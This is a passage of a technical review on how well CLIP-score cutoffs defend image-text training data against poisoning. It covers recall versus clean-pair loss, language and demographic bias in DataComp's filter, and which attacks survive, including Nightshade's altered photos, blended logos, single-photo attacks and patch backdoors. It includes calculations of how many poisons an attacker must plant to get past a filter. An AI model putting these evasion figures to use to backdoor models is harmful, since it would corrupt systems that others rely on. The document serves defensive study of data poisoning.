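The poor chest X-ray result was mostly due to the model used for scoring. Zhang and colleagues first used BiomedCLIP, which was trained on a broad range of biomedical images, and got the AUROC of 64.1% in the table. A CLIP model that they trained on the X-ray dataset itself, with 40% of the reports swapped, reached 76.5%. CheXzero, trained on clean X-rays and reports from the same collection, reached 88.4%.

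In all three cases the swapped report came from a patient with the same disease label. Swapping reports at random instead raised AUROC by only two or three points. The choice of scorer mattered about ten times as much as how close the false report was to the true one. That ratio won't hold for photos of pets, which any general CLIP model handles well, but the result suggests that a cutoff protects familiar concepts better than obscure ones, such as a rare plant or a local politician.

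A scorer can learn from data with 40% of the reports swapped and still find the swaps, because random errors largely cancel out. An attacker's poisons don't cancel out this way, since they all push the model toward the same mistake. Even so, *Better Safe than Sorry* (2023) describes a method that briefly trains a model on the suspect data, scores the pairs with it, and cuts the poison rate among the pairs it classifies as safe from 0.05% to as little as 0.000375%.

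Text printed in an image, which T-MARS masks, could also help a mismatched poison pass the cutoff. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) reports that CLIP scores correlate strongly with whether the caption's words appear in the image, so a cat photo with "dog" printed across it would probably score higher with a dog caption than the plain photo. *The Devil is in the Details* proposes mirroring the image before scoring it. OpenAI trained CLIP without mirrored images, so the model reads reversed letters badly but still recognizes a reversed cat. Both findings concern ordinary web data, and the effect on recall is an inference.

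### Alt-text blurs the difference

Alt-text often describes its image poorly, which lowers the average clean score and widens the spread. Both changes make *d* smaller. The film posters in the table have a similar problem, because a correctly matched plot summary may describe little of what the poster shows. AUROC was about nine points lower on them than on COCO. Raw alt-text may give better or worse results than the posters. Li's results on CC3M suggest that crude poisons are still easy to find among cleaned alt-text, since nearly all of them fell in the bottom 5%. In a raw crawl, more clean pairs would also score that low, so a builder would have to discard more of them to remove the poisons.

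### More elaborate filters add little here

Both LEMoN and TraceGuard look beyond the single pair. LEMoN starts with the cosine distance between image and text, 1 − *S*, and adds two comparisons with similar pairs:

$$s=(1-S)+\beta s_n+\gamma s_m$$

*s_n* measures how far an image's caption is from the captions of the most similar images. *s_m* compares the image with those paired with the most similar captions. A cat photo with a dog caption should look suspicious on both measures, because similar photos have cat captions and similar captions come with dog photos. The weights β and γ set how much these neighbors count.

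LEMoN barely helped on ordinary photos. With weights tuned on labelled examples, it raised AUROC on COCO from 93.8% to 95.6% but scored slightly below plain CLIP similarity on Flickr30k. With fixed weights, it did worse than CLIP similarity on both datasets. The clearest gain was on chest X-rays, where the tuned version reached 70.4% with the weak scorer.

TraceGuard uses similar comparisons for a different purpose. Li and colleagues reason that a small set of poisons can change a model only if they all push it the same way, so the poisons should have something in common even when each pair looks plausible. TraceGuard computes six measures for every pair. Some check whether an image's neighbors and its caption's neighbors agree. Others detect phrases that recur across the dataset, or a phrase whose removal makes the caption fit its surroundings better. TraceGuard combines the measures into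 five rankings, finds pairs near the top of several, and uses the data to set how many to remove.

Across all 19 attacks in Li's study, TraceGuard had an average recall of 98.4%, compared with 36.5% for the CLIP-score cutoff. Most of that gap comes from attacks whose pairs look plausible. On plainly mismatched captions, the simple cutoff did about as well:

| Attack | CLIP-score cutoff: recall | TraceGuard: recall |
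|---|---|---|
| Single photo | 100% | 100% |
| Yang's attack | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| Patch backdoor | 97.4% | 100% |

The losses of clean pairs were almost identical. A third filter, VDC, which uses a vision-language model to look for inconsistencies between image and text, did much worse on the single-photo attack. It removed 32% of the poisons and 31% of the clean pairs, hardly better than discarding pairs at random.

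The 2026 results therefore make the cutoff look better against crude mismatches than Shan's 89% did, and they fill the gap Yang's team left. They don't establish how it performs on a raw crawl, and neither do TraceGuard's own results. On datasets with no poisons, TraceGuard removed 5–10% of the pairs when they came from a single source and 20% when the sources were mixed, as they are on the web. Li and colleagues measured TraceGuard's running time on datasets of up to about 600,000 pairs, while DataComp's pool has 12.8 billion.

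## How many clean pairs are lost, and which ones?

Almost all the pairs a cutoff removes are clean, because poisons make up a tiny share of a realistic pool. Suppose an attacker gets 300 poisons into a dataset of 3 million pairs, and the cutoff removes 89% of the poisons and 10% of the clean pairs, as it did against the dirty-label poisons of Shan and colleagues. It then removes 267 poisons and about 300,000 clean pairs, so about one in every 1,100 removed pairs is a poison, a precision of 0.09%.

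Losing clean pairs can be worthwhile, because "clean" only means that nobody planted the pair, and many clean pairs are junk that a model does better without. But a cutoff removes a much larger share of the clean pairs in some languages and subjects than in others.

### Why the published precision is so much higher

Shan and colleagues report 91% precision for the same filter, but that figure depends on their test set being about half poison. The ratio of poisons to clean pairs among the removed pairs equals the ratio in the pool multiplied by *R*/*C*, where *R* is recall and *C* is clean loss. Here *R*/*C* is 8.9, so if the pool has one poison per 10,000 pairs, the removed pairs have about one per 1,100.

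The paper doesn't state the mix of poisoned and clean pairs, which also seems to vary from test to test. Against the optimized poisons, two filters each had 47% recall and 10% clean loss, but one has a reported precision of 63% and the other 73%. If both had been tested on the same pairs, their precision would be equal. The first figure implies a test set that was 27% poison and the second 37%, so the ten-point gap doesn't show that either filter is better.

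Even the better filter in Li and colleagues' COCO test, where *R*/*C* was about 21, would raise precision in the 3-million-pair example to only 0.2%. At 89% recall, clean loss would have to be below 0.01% for half of the removed pairs to be poisons.

### When the loss costs nothing

Gadre and colleagues ranked a pool of 1.28 billion pairs by L/14 score and trained models on different shares of it. "Retrieval" in the table covers tasks such as matching photos with captions.

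| Share of pool kept | ImageNet accuracy | Retrieval | Average over 38 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 45.9% | 0.419 | 0.437 |
| 50% | 54.8% | 0.469 | 0.528 |
| 40% | 56.4% | 0.468 | 0.529 |
| 30% | 57.8% | 0.466 | 0.529 |
| 20% | 57.0% | 0.455 | 0.521 |
| 10% | 52.8% | 0.413 | 0.486 |

Discarding the lowest-scoring half of the pool improves the model on every measure, so any poisons in that half can be removed without hurting performance. Tightening the cutoff from keeping 50% of the pool to keeping 30% still raises ImageNet accuracy and leaves the average flat. Going from 30% to 20% lowers performance by less than one point, and going to 10% lowers it by four to five points.

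Small differences in this table mean little. A random tenth of the pool averaged 0.442, slightly more than the whole pool, although its ImageNet accuracy was lower. *Variance Alignment Score* (2024) also reports different results when repeating the CLIP-score baseline, and suggests that some links had died.

The best share of the pool to keep also depends on the task. With B/32 as the scorer, keeping 50% gave better retrieval than keeping 30% (0.484 versus 0.475), but ImageNet accuracy was three points lower. A builder who tightens the cutoff for security would therefore start to lose retrieval performance before ImageNet accuracy.

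*T-MARS* (Maini, Goyal et al., 2023) tested a second, much stricter cut on data that had already passed LAION's cutoff. It kept only the half of each LAION subset with the highest CLIP scores and trained for the same number of steps as on the full subset. ImageNet accuracy fell in all six comparisons, but only by 0.3 to 1.1 points.

A lighter cut may not reduce accuracy. The same paper tests a filter that fine-tunes a CLIP model on cleaner captions, averages each pair's similarity over the fine-tuning, and drops the lowest tenth of LAION. This filter raised ImageNet accuracy in all six comparisons, in one case from 26.3% to 28.2%. It removes the same share of LAION as the filter in Shan's test, though it isn't quite a plain CLIP-score cutoff.

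Shan and colleagues are more pessimistic about false positives. Discussing a filter based on training loss, they argue that unusual clean examples help a generator handle borderline cases and that losing them would probably hurt it significantly, though they didn't measure this. The two views are compatible if the unusual examples matter for rare subjects that hardly affect ImageNet accuracy.

### More training favors a looser cutoff

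All of DataComp's results come from a fixed amount of training, equal to one pass over the unfiltered pool. In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024), the T-MARS group varied that amount, training models on 32 million to 640 million samples (counting repeats) from a pool of 128 million pairs.

At 32 million samples, keeping only the top 10–20% by CLIP score worked best and keeping the top 40% worked worst. At 640 million, the order reversed. LAION-style filtering, which kept about a tenth of the pool, beat no filtering by 7.5 points at 128 million samples but did worse than no filtering beyond about 450 million.

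The explanation is repetition. By 450 million samples, the model had seen each pair in the filtered set about 35 times, and a pair teaches less each time. The paper models a network's error *y* after *n* samples as

$$y=a\,n^{b}+d$$

where *a* and *d* are constants and *b* is negative. The further *b* is below zero, the faster the error falls. Ranking pairs by T-MARS score, the group fitted a *b* of −0.18 for the top tenth of the pool and −0.10 for the fourth tenth. Then they let *b* shrink with repetition:

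$$b_{k+1}=b\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{k/h}$$

Here *k* is the number of times the model has already seen the data, and *h* is the number of repeats after which the data is half as useful. By their fourth repetition, pairs from the top 10% were less useful than unseen pairs ranked between the top 20% and the top 30%. According to the fitted model, it is best to keep the top 10% for up to 100 million samples, the top 20% up to about 350 million, and the top 30% after that.

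A developer with plenty of computing power and a limited pool has a good reason to loosen the cutoff, but doing so lets more poisons through. If the ratios carried over to DataComp's full pool, LAION-style filtering would stop helping at about 45 billion samples, 3.5 times DataComp's budget. That point could come much later on larger pools, according to the paper, because CLIP's loss compares each pair with the others and a bigger set offers far more comparisons.

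Losing clean pairs can also help the attacker directly. Shan and colleagues found, for their optimized poisons, that the number needed for a successful attack grows in proportion to the number of clean pairs about the concept. If that holds for cruder poisons, the ratio of surviving poisons to surviving clean pairs is what counts:

$$\frac{\text{ratio after}}{\text{ratio before}}=\frac{1-R}{1-C}$$

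At 89% recall and 10% clean loss, the ratio falls by a factor of eight. On a raw crawl, where the same recall might come with a clean loss of about 73%, it falls by a factor of only 2.5. (Both figures assume that clean pairs about the targeted concept are lost at the average rate. Plainly captioned dog photos probably do better than that.)

### Which clean pairs score low

CLIP scores are highest for literal English captions of subjects that are common in the scorer's training data. A cat photo with the alt-text "Milo, summer 2014" is correctly captioned, but the caption doesn't indicate that Milo is a cat. "The newest member of the family" is also true but hard to match. Rare subjects are hard to match too, as the chest X-rays showed. It is unknown how often a cutoff removes good pairs for each of these reasons.

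Hong and colleagues sorted about 400,000 CommonPool pairs by type of website. Stock-photo sites had the highest share of pairs kept, 20 percentage points above the next category. Stock-photo sellers presumably describe their pictures literally so that buyers can find them. News and media sites as a group had a below-average share, perhaps because a caption about an event often describes little of what the photo shows.

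Some low-scoring alt-text is not worth keeping. The same paper cites a survey of a million popular home pages, in which 10.9% of images with alt-text had text such as "blank".

### The audit of DataComp's filter

Hong's team applied DataComp's L/14 cutoff to 12.8 million pairs from CommonPool and compared the share of pairs kept (the pass rate) across groups. A group's clean loss is in effect 100% minus its pass rate.

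The filter removed non-English pairs at a much higher rate than English ones. In a random sample of 100,000 pairs, software identified 35.5% of the texts as English, and 48% of those pairs passed. The overall pass rate was 30%, so only about 20% of the other pairs must have passed. Filtering therefore raised the English share of the data to roughly 57%.

English had the highest pass rate, which is not surprising because OpenAI trained CLIP on English text. The next-highest pass rates included Spanish, Dutch, French, Catalan, German and Portuguese, which Hong and colleagues think may benefit from their similarity to English. Languages that were rarer in the pool also tended to have lower pass rates, a pattern they call "exclusion amplification". They extend the criticism to LAION's multilingual data, but LAION scored those pairs with a multilingual CLIP model, so these pass rates may not apply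 to them.

To compare regions, they used website domains (such as those ending in a country code), web server locations, and a list of news sites. Western countries generally had higher pass rates by all three measures. When they repeated the analysis on English text alone, the gap narrowed and some non-Western regions had high pass rates. Language therefore seems to explain much of the regional gap, but not all of it.

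The results for social groups are less uniform. Captions containing words such as "gay", "lesbian" or "transgender" passed much less often than captions with other identity words. Captions mentioning a woman or women passed 61% of the time, twice the overall rate.

Images of women passed the filter slightly less often than images of men. The team ran a face-analysis program on 100,000 images and kept the roughly 11,000 with exactly one face. The program classified 42% more of these faces as male than female before filtering, and 64% more afterwards. A second method, which compared each face with photos of people who had stated their own gender, gave pass rates of 28% for men and 25% for women. With about 5,500 images, that difference is a little over two standard errors, so it is probably real but not precisely measured. The direction of the gap also varied with age, with female faces passing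 more often among young people and male faces passing more often among older people.

Images that the second method classified as Asian had the lowest pass rate, followed by White, Latino and Black. White faces were two-thirds of the sample, so the largest group did not have the highest pass rate. These labels are a model's guesses from appearance, and in a test on photos with known answers, the method was right only 65% of the time for Latina women.

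Hong and colleagues note that these results don't show that belonging to a group causes a pair to fail. Some groups may appear more often on websites with careful alt-text. Dropping a group's pairs loses little if their captions are poor, but if the scorer works poorly in the group's language, the cutoff discards good pairs and is probably also bad at telling true captions from false ones. In a language where the scorer doesn't work at all, a cutoff that removes 80% of clean pairs would also remove about 80% of poisoned ones, which is no better than discarding pairs at random.

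### A stricter cutoff for everything, or for some concepts

The simplest way to catch more poisons is to raise the cutoff for the whole pool. By extrapolation from Shan's test, 99% recall would require a B/32 cutoff of about 0.320, which would keep around 12% of CommonPool. In Gadre and colleagues' experiments on 1.28 billion pairs, filtering with B/32 gave an average score of 0.527 when keeping the top 30%, 0.515 for the top 20% and 0.483 for the top 10%. Going from 89% to 99% recall would therefore lower average performance by roughly four points.

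A defender could instead be strict only with pairs that mention a sensitive concept. Shan and colleagues counted how often words occur in LAION-Aesthetic, a subset of LAION-5B, and found "dog" in 0.1% of the captions. In a dataset of 3 million pairs, that is about 3,000 clean pairs. If all 300 poisons also mention dogs, the calculation changes completely:

| Cutoff applied to | Clean loss where applied | Poisons removed | Clean pairs removed | Precision |
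|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 10% | 267 | 300,000 | 0.09% |
| All pairs | 43% | 297 | 1,290,000 | 0.02% |
| Pairs mentioning "dog" | 10% | 267 | 300 | 47% |
| Pairs mentioning "dog" | 43% | 297 | 1,290 | 19% |

These figures are calculated, and the 43% comes from the earlier extrapolation. The filter in the last row catches 99% of the poisons and loses 0.04% of the dataset, including nearly half of the clean pairs about dogs.

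It is hard to know which concept to protect, because ordinary variation hides a sudden rise in captions about, for example, dogs. When Shan and colleagues drew two random samples of 500,000 pairs from LAION-5B, about 19% of concepts differed in frequency by more than 30% between the samples. For more than 91% of the concepts they attacked, adding 300 poisoned pairs changed the frequency by less than 30%.

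The defender has to write the list in advance. Ten words that are popular in image-generation prompts each appeared in 0.07% of captions on average. A hundred such words would cover at most 7% of the pairs, which is manageable. A thousand could cover up to 70%, and the rule would then be close to applying a stricter cutoff to every pair. The list also needs related words, since an attacker could write "puppy" instead of "dog".

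A developer might well want to use a stricter cutoff to protect words for religious, ethnic or sexual minorities, because a planted association with one of those groups could do real harm. But Hong found that the ordinary cutoff already removes an unusually large share of pairs for some of these groups. A stricter one would remove more.

### Checking the flagged pairs by hand

Human reviewers could in principle recover the clean pairs. At ten seconds each, the 300,000 flagged pairs in the example would take one person about 830 hours, or 21 working weeks, and the reviewer would come across a poisoned pair roughly every three hours. Flagging a tenth of CommonPool would leave 1.28 billion pairs to review, which would take one person about 1,800 years of full-time work.

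The reviewer would also find many false captions that nobody planted. Maini and colleagues looked at 500 LAION pairs and judged that in 3.7% the caption had nothing to do with the image, typically because the original image was missing. At that rate, 3 million LAION pairs would contain about 110,000 ordinary mismatches, or 370 for every poisoned pair. The reviewer can discard both kinds without telling them apart. Review therefore mostly serves to save good pairs, and a good pair from a web crawl is rarely worth ten seconds of someone's time.

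Review is more practical for a short list of concepts. In the dog example, the looser cutoff flags 567 pairs, which one person could check in under two hours. The stricter cutoff flags about 1,600, which would take an afternoon. The reviewer could then put the correctly captioned dogs back, so even the stricter cutoff would lose almost no clean data.

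## Do the poisons that survive still work?

Poisoned pairs that survive the cutoff often still work. Three can be enough to make a CLIP model misclassify one chosen photo, although a backdoor or an attack on an image generator seems to need a few hundred. Whether a cutoff stops an attack therefore depends on both its recall and how many pairs the attacker planted.

Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers planted a known number of poisons and applied no filter. Treating those poisons as survivors may slightly understate the cutoff's benefit, because real survivors are the poisons with the highest scores. A cat photo captioned as a dog that passes because it looks slightly like a dog may affect the model less than a typical poison, but no one has measured how much less.

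### The first measurements

For their single-photo attack, Carlini and Terzis chose a random photo and a random wrong label from ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They planted the poisoned pairs in a dataset of 3 million pairs and trained CLIP for 30 passes through the data. With three poisons, the attack worked 40% of the time. In a second dataset, which had 15 million pairs, the attack worked 20% of the time with 15 poisons. Each rate comes from only 32 trials, so the 40% has a standard error of about nine percentage points.

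Backdoors took about a hundred times as many pairs. With 300 poisons in 3 million pairs, the success rate was 50%.

Each model took about 100 GPU-hours to train, so for further tests of the backdoor Carlini and Terzis used a steadier measure that needed fewer models, the backdoor z-score:

$$z=\frac{\bar s_{\text{patch}}-\bar s_{\text{plain}}}{\sigma_{\text{plain}}}$$

Here $\bar s_{\text{patch}}$ is the average similarity between the embeddings of two images that carry the patch, $\bar s_{\text{plain}}$ is the same average without the patch, and $\sigma_{\text{plain}}$ is the standard deviation of the similarities without it. Two random photos typically had a similarity of 0.1. After training with 300 poisons, adding the patch to both raised it to 0.78, about five standard deviations higher. (The paper's formula divides by the variance, but its reported values only make sense with the standard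 deviation.)

They then varied the dataset size while keeping the number of poisons fixed. With 300 poisons, the z-score stayed level from 50,000 pairs to 3 million. With 75, it was just as high for datasets of up to a million pairs but fell at two and three million. A high z-score means that the model embeds patched images close together, but not necessarily near the word "dog", so this is only indirect evidence about success rates.

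### Newer success rates

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, repeated both attacks on the 2.3 million pairs they could still download from the smaller dataset. With 0.01% of the pairs poisoned, or about 230, both attacks succeeded 100% of the time, though the single-photo result seems to be based on only one photo. At the same poison rate, the patch backdoor succeeded 100% of the time on a larger dataset and 97% on a third. Less conspicuous triggers, such as a color filter over the whole image, needed about ten times as many poisons to reach success rates of 67–98%.

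In *ToxicTextCLIP*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) attacked 24 photos at once in a dataset of a million pairs, giving each photo 35 captions about the wrong subject. Plain caption swaps worked on 15 of the 24 photos in one dataset and 16 in another, or about 65% overall. With the same number of more carefully written captions, the attack worked on 23 and 22 photos, respectively.

A higher poison rate doesn't guarantee that a backdoor will work. Zhang and colleagues trained undefended CLIP models on a million pairs, 0.5% of them poisoned, and the backdoors succeeded 71–99% of the time, depending on the trigger. On a much smaller dataset, Visual Genome, they raised the rate to 5%, but the patch backdoor worked only 7% of the time. Perhaps a model trained on so little data learns everything badly, including the backdoor.

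### From recall to survivors

If a CLIP-score cutoff catches 89% of poisoned pairs, the recall measured for Shan's dirty-label poisons, 33 of 300 planted pairs survive. That is plenty for an attack on a single photo, since three pairs worked 40% of the time and 35 worked about 65% of the time. It is probably too few for a patch backdoor in 3 million pairs, because even 75 had a weaker effect in a dataset that size.

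To end up with *n* survivors on average, an attacker has to plant

$$\frac{n}{1-R}$$

pairs, where *R* is recall. (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, use the same division to estimate how many web pages an attacker would have to target.) The table compares 89% recall with the 97.4% that Li and colleagues measured for a patch backdoor:

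| Survivors wanted | Pairs to plant at 89% recall | Pairs to plant at 97.4% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 115 |
| 35 | 320 | 1,350 |
| 300 | 2,700 | 11,500 |
| 1,000 | 9,100 | 38,500 |

The number of poisoned pairs that survive the cutoff matters more than the share it removes. A recall of 89% can defeat a backdoor campaign of 300 pairs but fail against one of 2,700.

Huang's team tested a filter that ranked pairs by how isolated their embeddings were, not by CLIP score. After they removed the most suspicious 10% of the data and retrained, attack success fell from 100% to zero for the patch backdoor and the single photo. For the color-filter backdoor, which started with about 2,300 poisons, it fell from 79% to 9.6%.

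They don't report how many of those 2,300 survived, but their AUROC of 99.62% limits the number. AUROC is the chance that a random poison ranks as more suspicious than a random clean pair. Any poison that survived must have ranked as less suspicious than roughly a tenth of the clean pairs. If a fraction *s* survived, AUROC can be at most about 1 − *s*/10, so *s* is at most 3.8%, or about 90 pairs. The filter therefore removed at least 96% of the poisons, and the attack still worked on almost one image in ten.

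### Poisons that share a photo

The numbers in the table are averages. If an attacker plants 27 pairs and each survives independently with probability 0.11, the chance that at least three survive is

$$1-\sum_{j=0}^{2}\binom{27}{j}(0.11)^j(0.89)^{27-j}\approx 58\%$$

Planting 56 pairs would raise it to about 95%.

Independence is a poor assumption for this attack, because every pair uses the same photo. Scale all embeddings to length 1, let *f* be the photo's embedding, and write each caption's embedding as the average over the attacker's captions, $\bar g$, plus a remainder $r_i$. The score of pair *i* is then

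$$S_i=f\cdot\bar g+f\cdot r_i$$

The first term is the same for all 27 pairs, and only the second changes with the caption. The first term depends on how well the photo fits the false label in general, so it should be higher for a cat photo labeled "dog" than for one labeled "boat".

The effect on survival depends on how much of the variation in scores comes from the shared term. If we assume normally distributed scores and the same average of three survivors, the chances are:

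| Share of variance from the shared term | Chance that at least three of 27 survive |
|---|---|
| None | 58% |
| Half | 34% |
| All | 11% |

In the last row, either all 27 survive or none do, and planting more captions for the same photo doesn't help. The true share is unknown but probably well above zero, since the captions all name the same subject.

This is reassuring for someone who wants to protect one particular photo, but less so if the attacker would accept any of several. Suppose each photo's captions either all survive or are all removed. With 24 photos, as in the experiment by Yao and colleagues, two or three would on average keep every caption. The chance that at least one does is 94%, assuming the photos pass or fail independently.

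It also makes recall hard to measure. If Li and colleagues tested only a few photos, their 100% recall for single-photo poisons could have been much lower with other photos, even if each photo had many captions.

Backdoor poisons each use a different image, so it is more accurate to treat their CLIP scores as independent, though the poisons still share a patch and a label. If the scores of 2,700 planted pairs were fully independent, between 250 and 350 pairs would almost always survive the cutoff.

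### Does a larger dataset dilute the survivors?

Carlini and Terzis concluded that once the number of poisons passes some threshold, enlarging the dataset does not weaken the attack. Graf and colleagues cite a similar result for language models, in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor regardless of model or dataset size.

The CLIP evidence for a minimum number of poisons is weaker than it first appears. In the runs with 300 poisons, the poisons never made up less than 0.01% of the data. The runs with 75 started to fail between 0.0075% and 0.004%. A minimum share of around 0.005% would explain these results as well as a minimum number would. The single-photo results don't favor a fixed number either, because 15 poisons in 15 million pairs did worse than three in 3 million, though with 32 trials each, that difference could be chance. The experiment does show that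 increasing the share from 0.01% to 0.6% made no difference.

Dataset size probably matters more for attacks on a common concept, such as "dog", than for attacks that target one photo or an odd patch. An attack on "dog" competes with every correctly captioned dog, but almost no clean pair contains the targeted photo or patch, so almost none contradicts the poisons. Consistent with this, Shan and colleagues found that plain mismatches worked better against concepts with fewer clean examples.

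### A cutoff can concentrate the poisons it misses

A cutoff also removes clean pairs, so the surviving poisons can make up a larger share of the data than before. Their share is multiplied by (1 − *R*)/*k*, where *R* is the cutoff's recall and *k* is the share of all pairs that it keeps. For example, if poisons make up 0.01% of the pool and all of them pass a top-30% rule, they make up 0.033% of the kept data. At 89% recall, their share would fall to about 0.004%.

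Under a fixed training budget, the model also trains on each surviving pair more often. With DataComp's budget, it makes 3.4 passes over the top 30% instead of one over the whole pool. Ignoring rounding, the total number of times it trains on a poisoned pair changes by the same factor, (1 − *R*)/*k*.

DataComp's released dataset, which also passed an image filter, is 11% of the pool. If the CLIP-score cutoff removes 89% of the poisons and the image filter removes none, 11% of them remain, and the model trains on each one nine times. It would then train on poisoned pairs about as often as it would with no filtering.

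This is all inference, since no published experiment tests how concentration after filtering affects an attack. The nearest evidence is the single-photo attack by Yao and colleagues, which succeeded 50% of the time by the second epoch and 96% after ten. Repetition seems to help, but the model was also learning from the rest of its training data during those epochs. For a backdoor, showing the model one patched image nine times may be less effective than showing it nine different patched images once each.

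Repetition also affects how far the early results apply to larger datasets. Carlini and Terzis trained for 30 epochs, so their model was trained on three poisons a total of 90 times. In a single pass over DataComp's pool, that total would be three. A few surviving poisons may therefore be less dangerous in very large training runs, but filtering removes some of that protection by increasing the number of passes over the remaining data.

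### Why forcing a larger attack still helps

If the cutoff removes 89% of poisoned pairs, an attacker needs about nine times as many for the same number to survive. If it removes 97.4%, the attacker needs 38 times as many. Targeting a single photo still takes only 27 or 115 pairs, respectively, which is hardly an obstacle, but a backdoor takes thousands.

Poisoning thousands of pairs may still be cheap. Huang and colleagues, citing earlier work on expired web domains, put the cost of poisoning 0.01% of a web-scale dataset at $10, and 0.1% at $10,000. In a dataset the size of LAION-400M, 0.01% is about 41,000 pairs. If the $10 price applies there, it would cover 2,700 poisoned pairs as well as 300.

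A larger campaign is easier to notice, though. In a dataset of 3 million pairs with roughly 3,000 dog captions, 300 poisons can pass for ordinary variation, but 2,700 would nearly double the number of dog captions. The developer would have to count them before applying the cutoff, because only about 300 of the poisons remain afterwards.

Some detectors don't benefit from the extra poisons. Huang's detector works because poisoned pairs have few close neighbors, and it was almost perfect at poisoning rates from 0.01% to 5%. At 10%, the poisons became each other's neighbors and AUROC fell to 65%, but it rose again when the researchers compared each pair with more neighbors.

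The cutoff looks most useful against plain mismatches aimed at image generators, because these attacks need many poisons to survive. Shan and colleagues trained a generator from scratch on a million pairs. Each concept they attacked had an average of 2,260 related clean pairs. With 500 poisons, 77% of the generated images failed to show the requested concept according to a CLIP classifier, and 82% according to human raters. With 1,000 poisons, the figures were 92% and 98%.

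They also updated three existing generators with 100,000 new pairs each. The models had been trained on an average of 986,000 clean samples per concept, but 750 poisons still gave a success rate of 85%, and 1,000 raised it above 90%. To get 1,000 poisons past a cutoff with 89% recall, the attacker would have to plant about 9,100. A batch of 100,000 LAION pairs would normally have around 100 captions that mention dogs, so thousands more should be easy to notice.

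## Which poisons does a cutoff tend to miss?

A cutoff tends to miss a poison if the caption accurately describes the image, if the caption is false but CLIP gives it a high score, or if someone replaces the image after CLIP has scored it. The best-documented case is an altered photo with an accurate caption, where a cutoff caught fewer than half of the poisons. The evidence on false captions with high scores is mostly indirect. Replacing images after scoring defeats a published score completely, but it is the easiest of these problems to fix.

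### Altered photos with honest captions

The optimized images in *Nightshade* are correctly captioned photos of, say, a dog, altered slightly so that their features inside an image generator resemble those of a cat. Shan and colleagues' filter caught 89% of their crudely mismatched pairs but 47% of these optimized ones, wrongly flagging 10% of clean pairs in both tests. Removing the flagged pairs before training lowered the attack's success rate by less than 4%.

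The attack survived the filter because it needs few poisons. Of the 300 that the researchers made for each concept, about 159 passed. Around 100 are enough to attack any of the four generators they tested, and 50 gave a success rate of 70–80%. An attacker has to plant about 190 pairs for 100 to survive, whereas getting 1,000 crude mismatches past the same filter takes about 9,100. Another 190 pairs would hardly stand out in a dataset of 3 million with roughly 3,000 captions about dogs.

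Shan and colleagues attribute the low recall to the two models' different training tasks. An image generator's feature extractor is trained to reconstruct pictures, so it may depend on fine detail. A CLIP-style scorer is trained to match pictures with text and relies more on high-level features. A change designed to mislead the generator therefore has little effect on the scorer.

The changes to the photos probably have little effect on the CLIP score, but they seem to have some. The photos and captions came from LAION-5B, so the pairs had already passed LAION's cutoff. If the changes had not affected the score, a filter that removes 10% of LAION should have removed about 10% of these pairs. It removed more. Assuming normally distributed scores with equal spread, the optimized pairs scored about 1.2 standard deviations below clean ones, compared with 2.5 for the crude mismatches. Some of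 the gap may come from cropping the photos to squares, or from choosing captions that concentrate on one concept. Scoring the same photos before and after the change would show how much of the gap the change itself causes.

A stricter cutoff doesn't look promising. Reducing 300 poisons to 50 would require catching 83% of them, which under the same assumption would mean discarding about 40% of LAION, and the attacker could respond by planting more.

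On a raw crawl, the cutoff could even help the attacker. If the scorer was ViT-B/32, a cutoff that removes a tenth of LAION would remove about 73% of the clean pairs in a raw pool but only 47% of these poisons. Discarding pairs at random would work better. The poisons would make up about twice as large a share of the data after filtering as before. (This assumes captions as good as LAION's. An attacker whose honest captions were as vague as ordinary alt-text would lose more of them.)

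Other automated checks did no better. An outlier detector based on training gradients caught less than 32% of the poisons at a clean loss of 10%. The researchers also replaced every caption with one generated by BLIP, an image-captioning model. This reduced attack success by less than 6%, because BLIP's captions for the altered photos often still named the original concept or a related one. SIEVE, the DataComp filter that compares alt-text with a generated caption, would presumably pass many of these images for the same reason.

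Shan and colleagues suggest that a developer could customize the scorer so that the changes to an image also affect the features the scorer computes. The scorer would then give an altered dog photo the features of a cat, so the photo would no longer match its caption about a dog and its score would fall. They left this idea to future work.

In their results, poisons made with one generator still succeeded at least 72% of the time against the others. The generators therefore seem to share much of the weakness, and the developer may not need to know which model the attacker used. But a scorer that depends on fine detail might be worse at judging ordinary captions, which would raise clean loss. An attacker with access to the new scorer could also optimize against it.

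### Logos that leave the caption true

A poison can work even when the captions accurately describe the images. In *Silent Branding Attack*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) blended logos into existing images and left the captions unchanged. For example, a caption describing a backpack is still accurate after a small logo is added to the backpack. An image generator fine-tuned on enough of these images starts adding the logo to its pictures even when the prompt doesn't include it.

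The logos changed the average CLIP score between image and caption by only 0.008 in each of two datasets. If every score in DataComp's pool fell by 0.008, a cutoff of 0.281 would remove roughly one in seven of the pairs that now pass, based on DataComp's figures for ViT-B/32. All of the removed pairs now score just above the cutoff. Jang and colleagues conclude from the small change in score, rather than from measured recall, that an attacker could easily bypass a CLIP filter.

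Crudely pasted logos changed the CLIP score by only 0.010–0.015, although human reviewers and GPT-4o easily noticed them. The score measures only how well an image fits its caption, and an obviously tampered image can still fit. Blended logos were hard to spot in any single image, and GPT-4o rejected those images about as often as it wrongly rejected untouched ones.

This attack needs far more poison than a web crawl is likely to contain. With one dataset, a logo appeared in 45% of generated images when every fine-tuning image had it, and in 10.5% when a quarter did. Tying the logo to a common phrase or a single kind of object was more efficient. The logo appeared in just under half of the relevant generated images with 5% of the data poisoned, and in 6.5–8.5% with 1%. Even 1% is a hundred times the share that some backdoors on CLIP need. For now, the threat is mainly to the smaller datasets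 that people share for fine-tuning.

The logos can also spread from one model to another. When Jang's group trained new models on a poisoned model's output, they reproduced the logo too. In one test, the poisoned model's images averaged a CLIP score of 0.313 with their prompts, compared with 0.314 for images from a model trained on clean data. If people posted both models' images online with the prompts as captions, a cutoff would keep them about equally often.

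Because every caption fits its image, Jang and colleagues argue for filters that examine images in groups. (TraceGuard also relies on what the poisons have in common.) When Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o several poisoned images at once, it could find the repeated logo and then recognize it in later images. The method takes too much computing power for large datasets, so they left a more efficient version to future work.

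### Captions that are only partly false

A caption can be accurate except for the one word that matters, such as "dog" in "a dog on the grass" for a photo of a cat on grass. The *FINEMATCH* scores suggest that such captions can pass LAION's cutoff.

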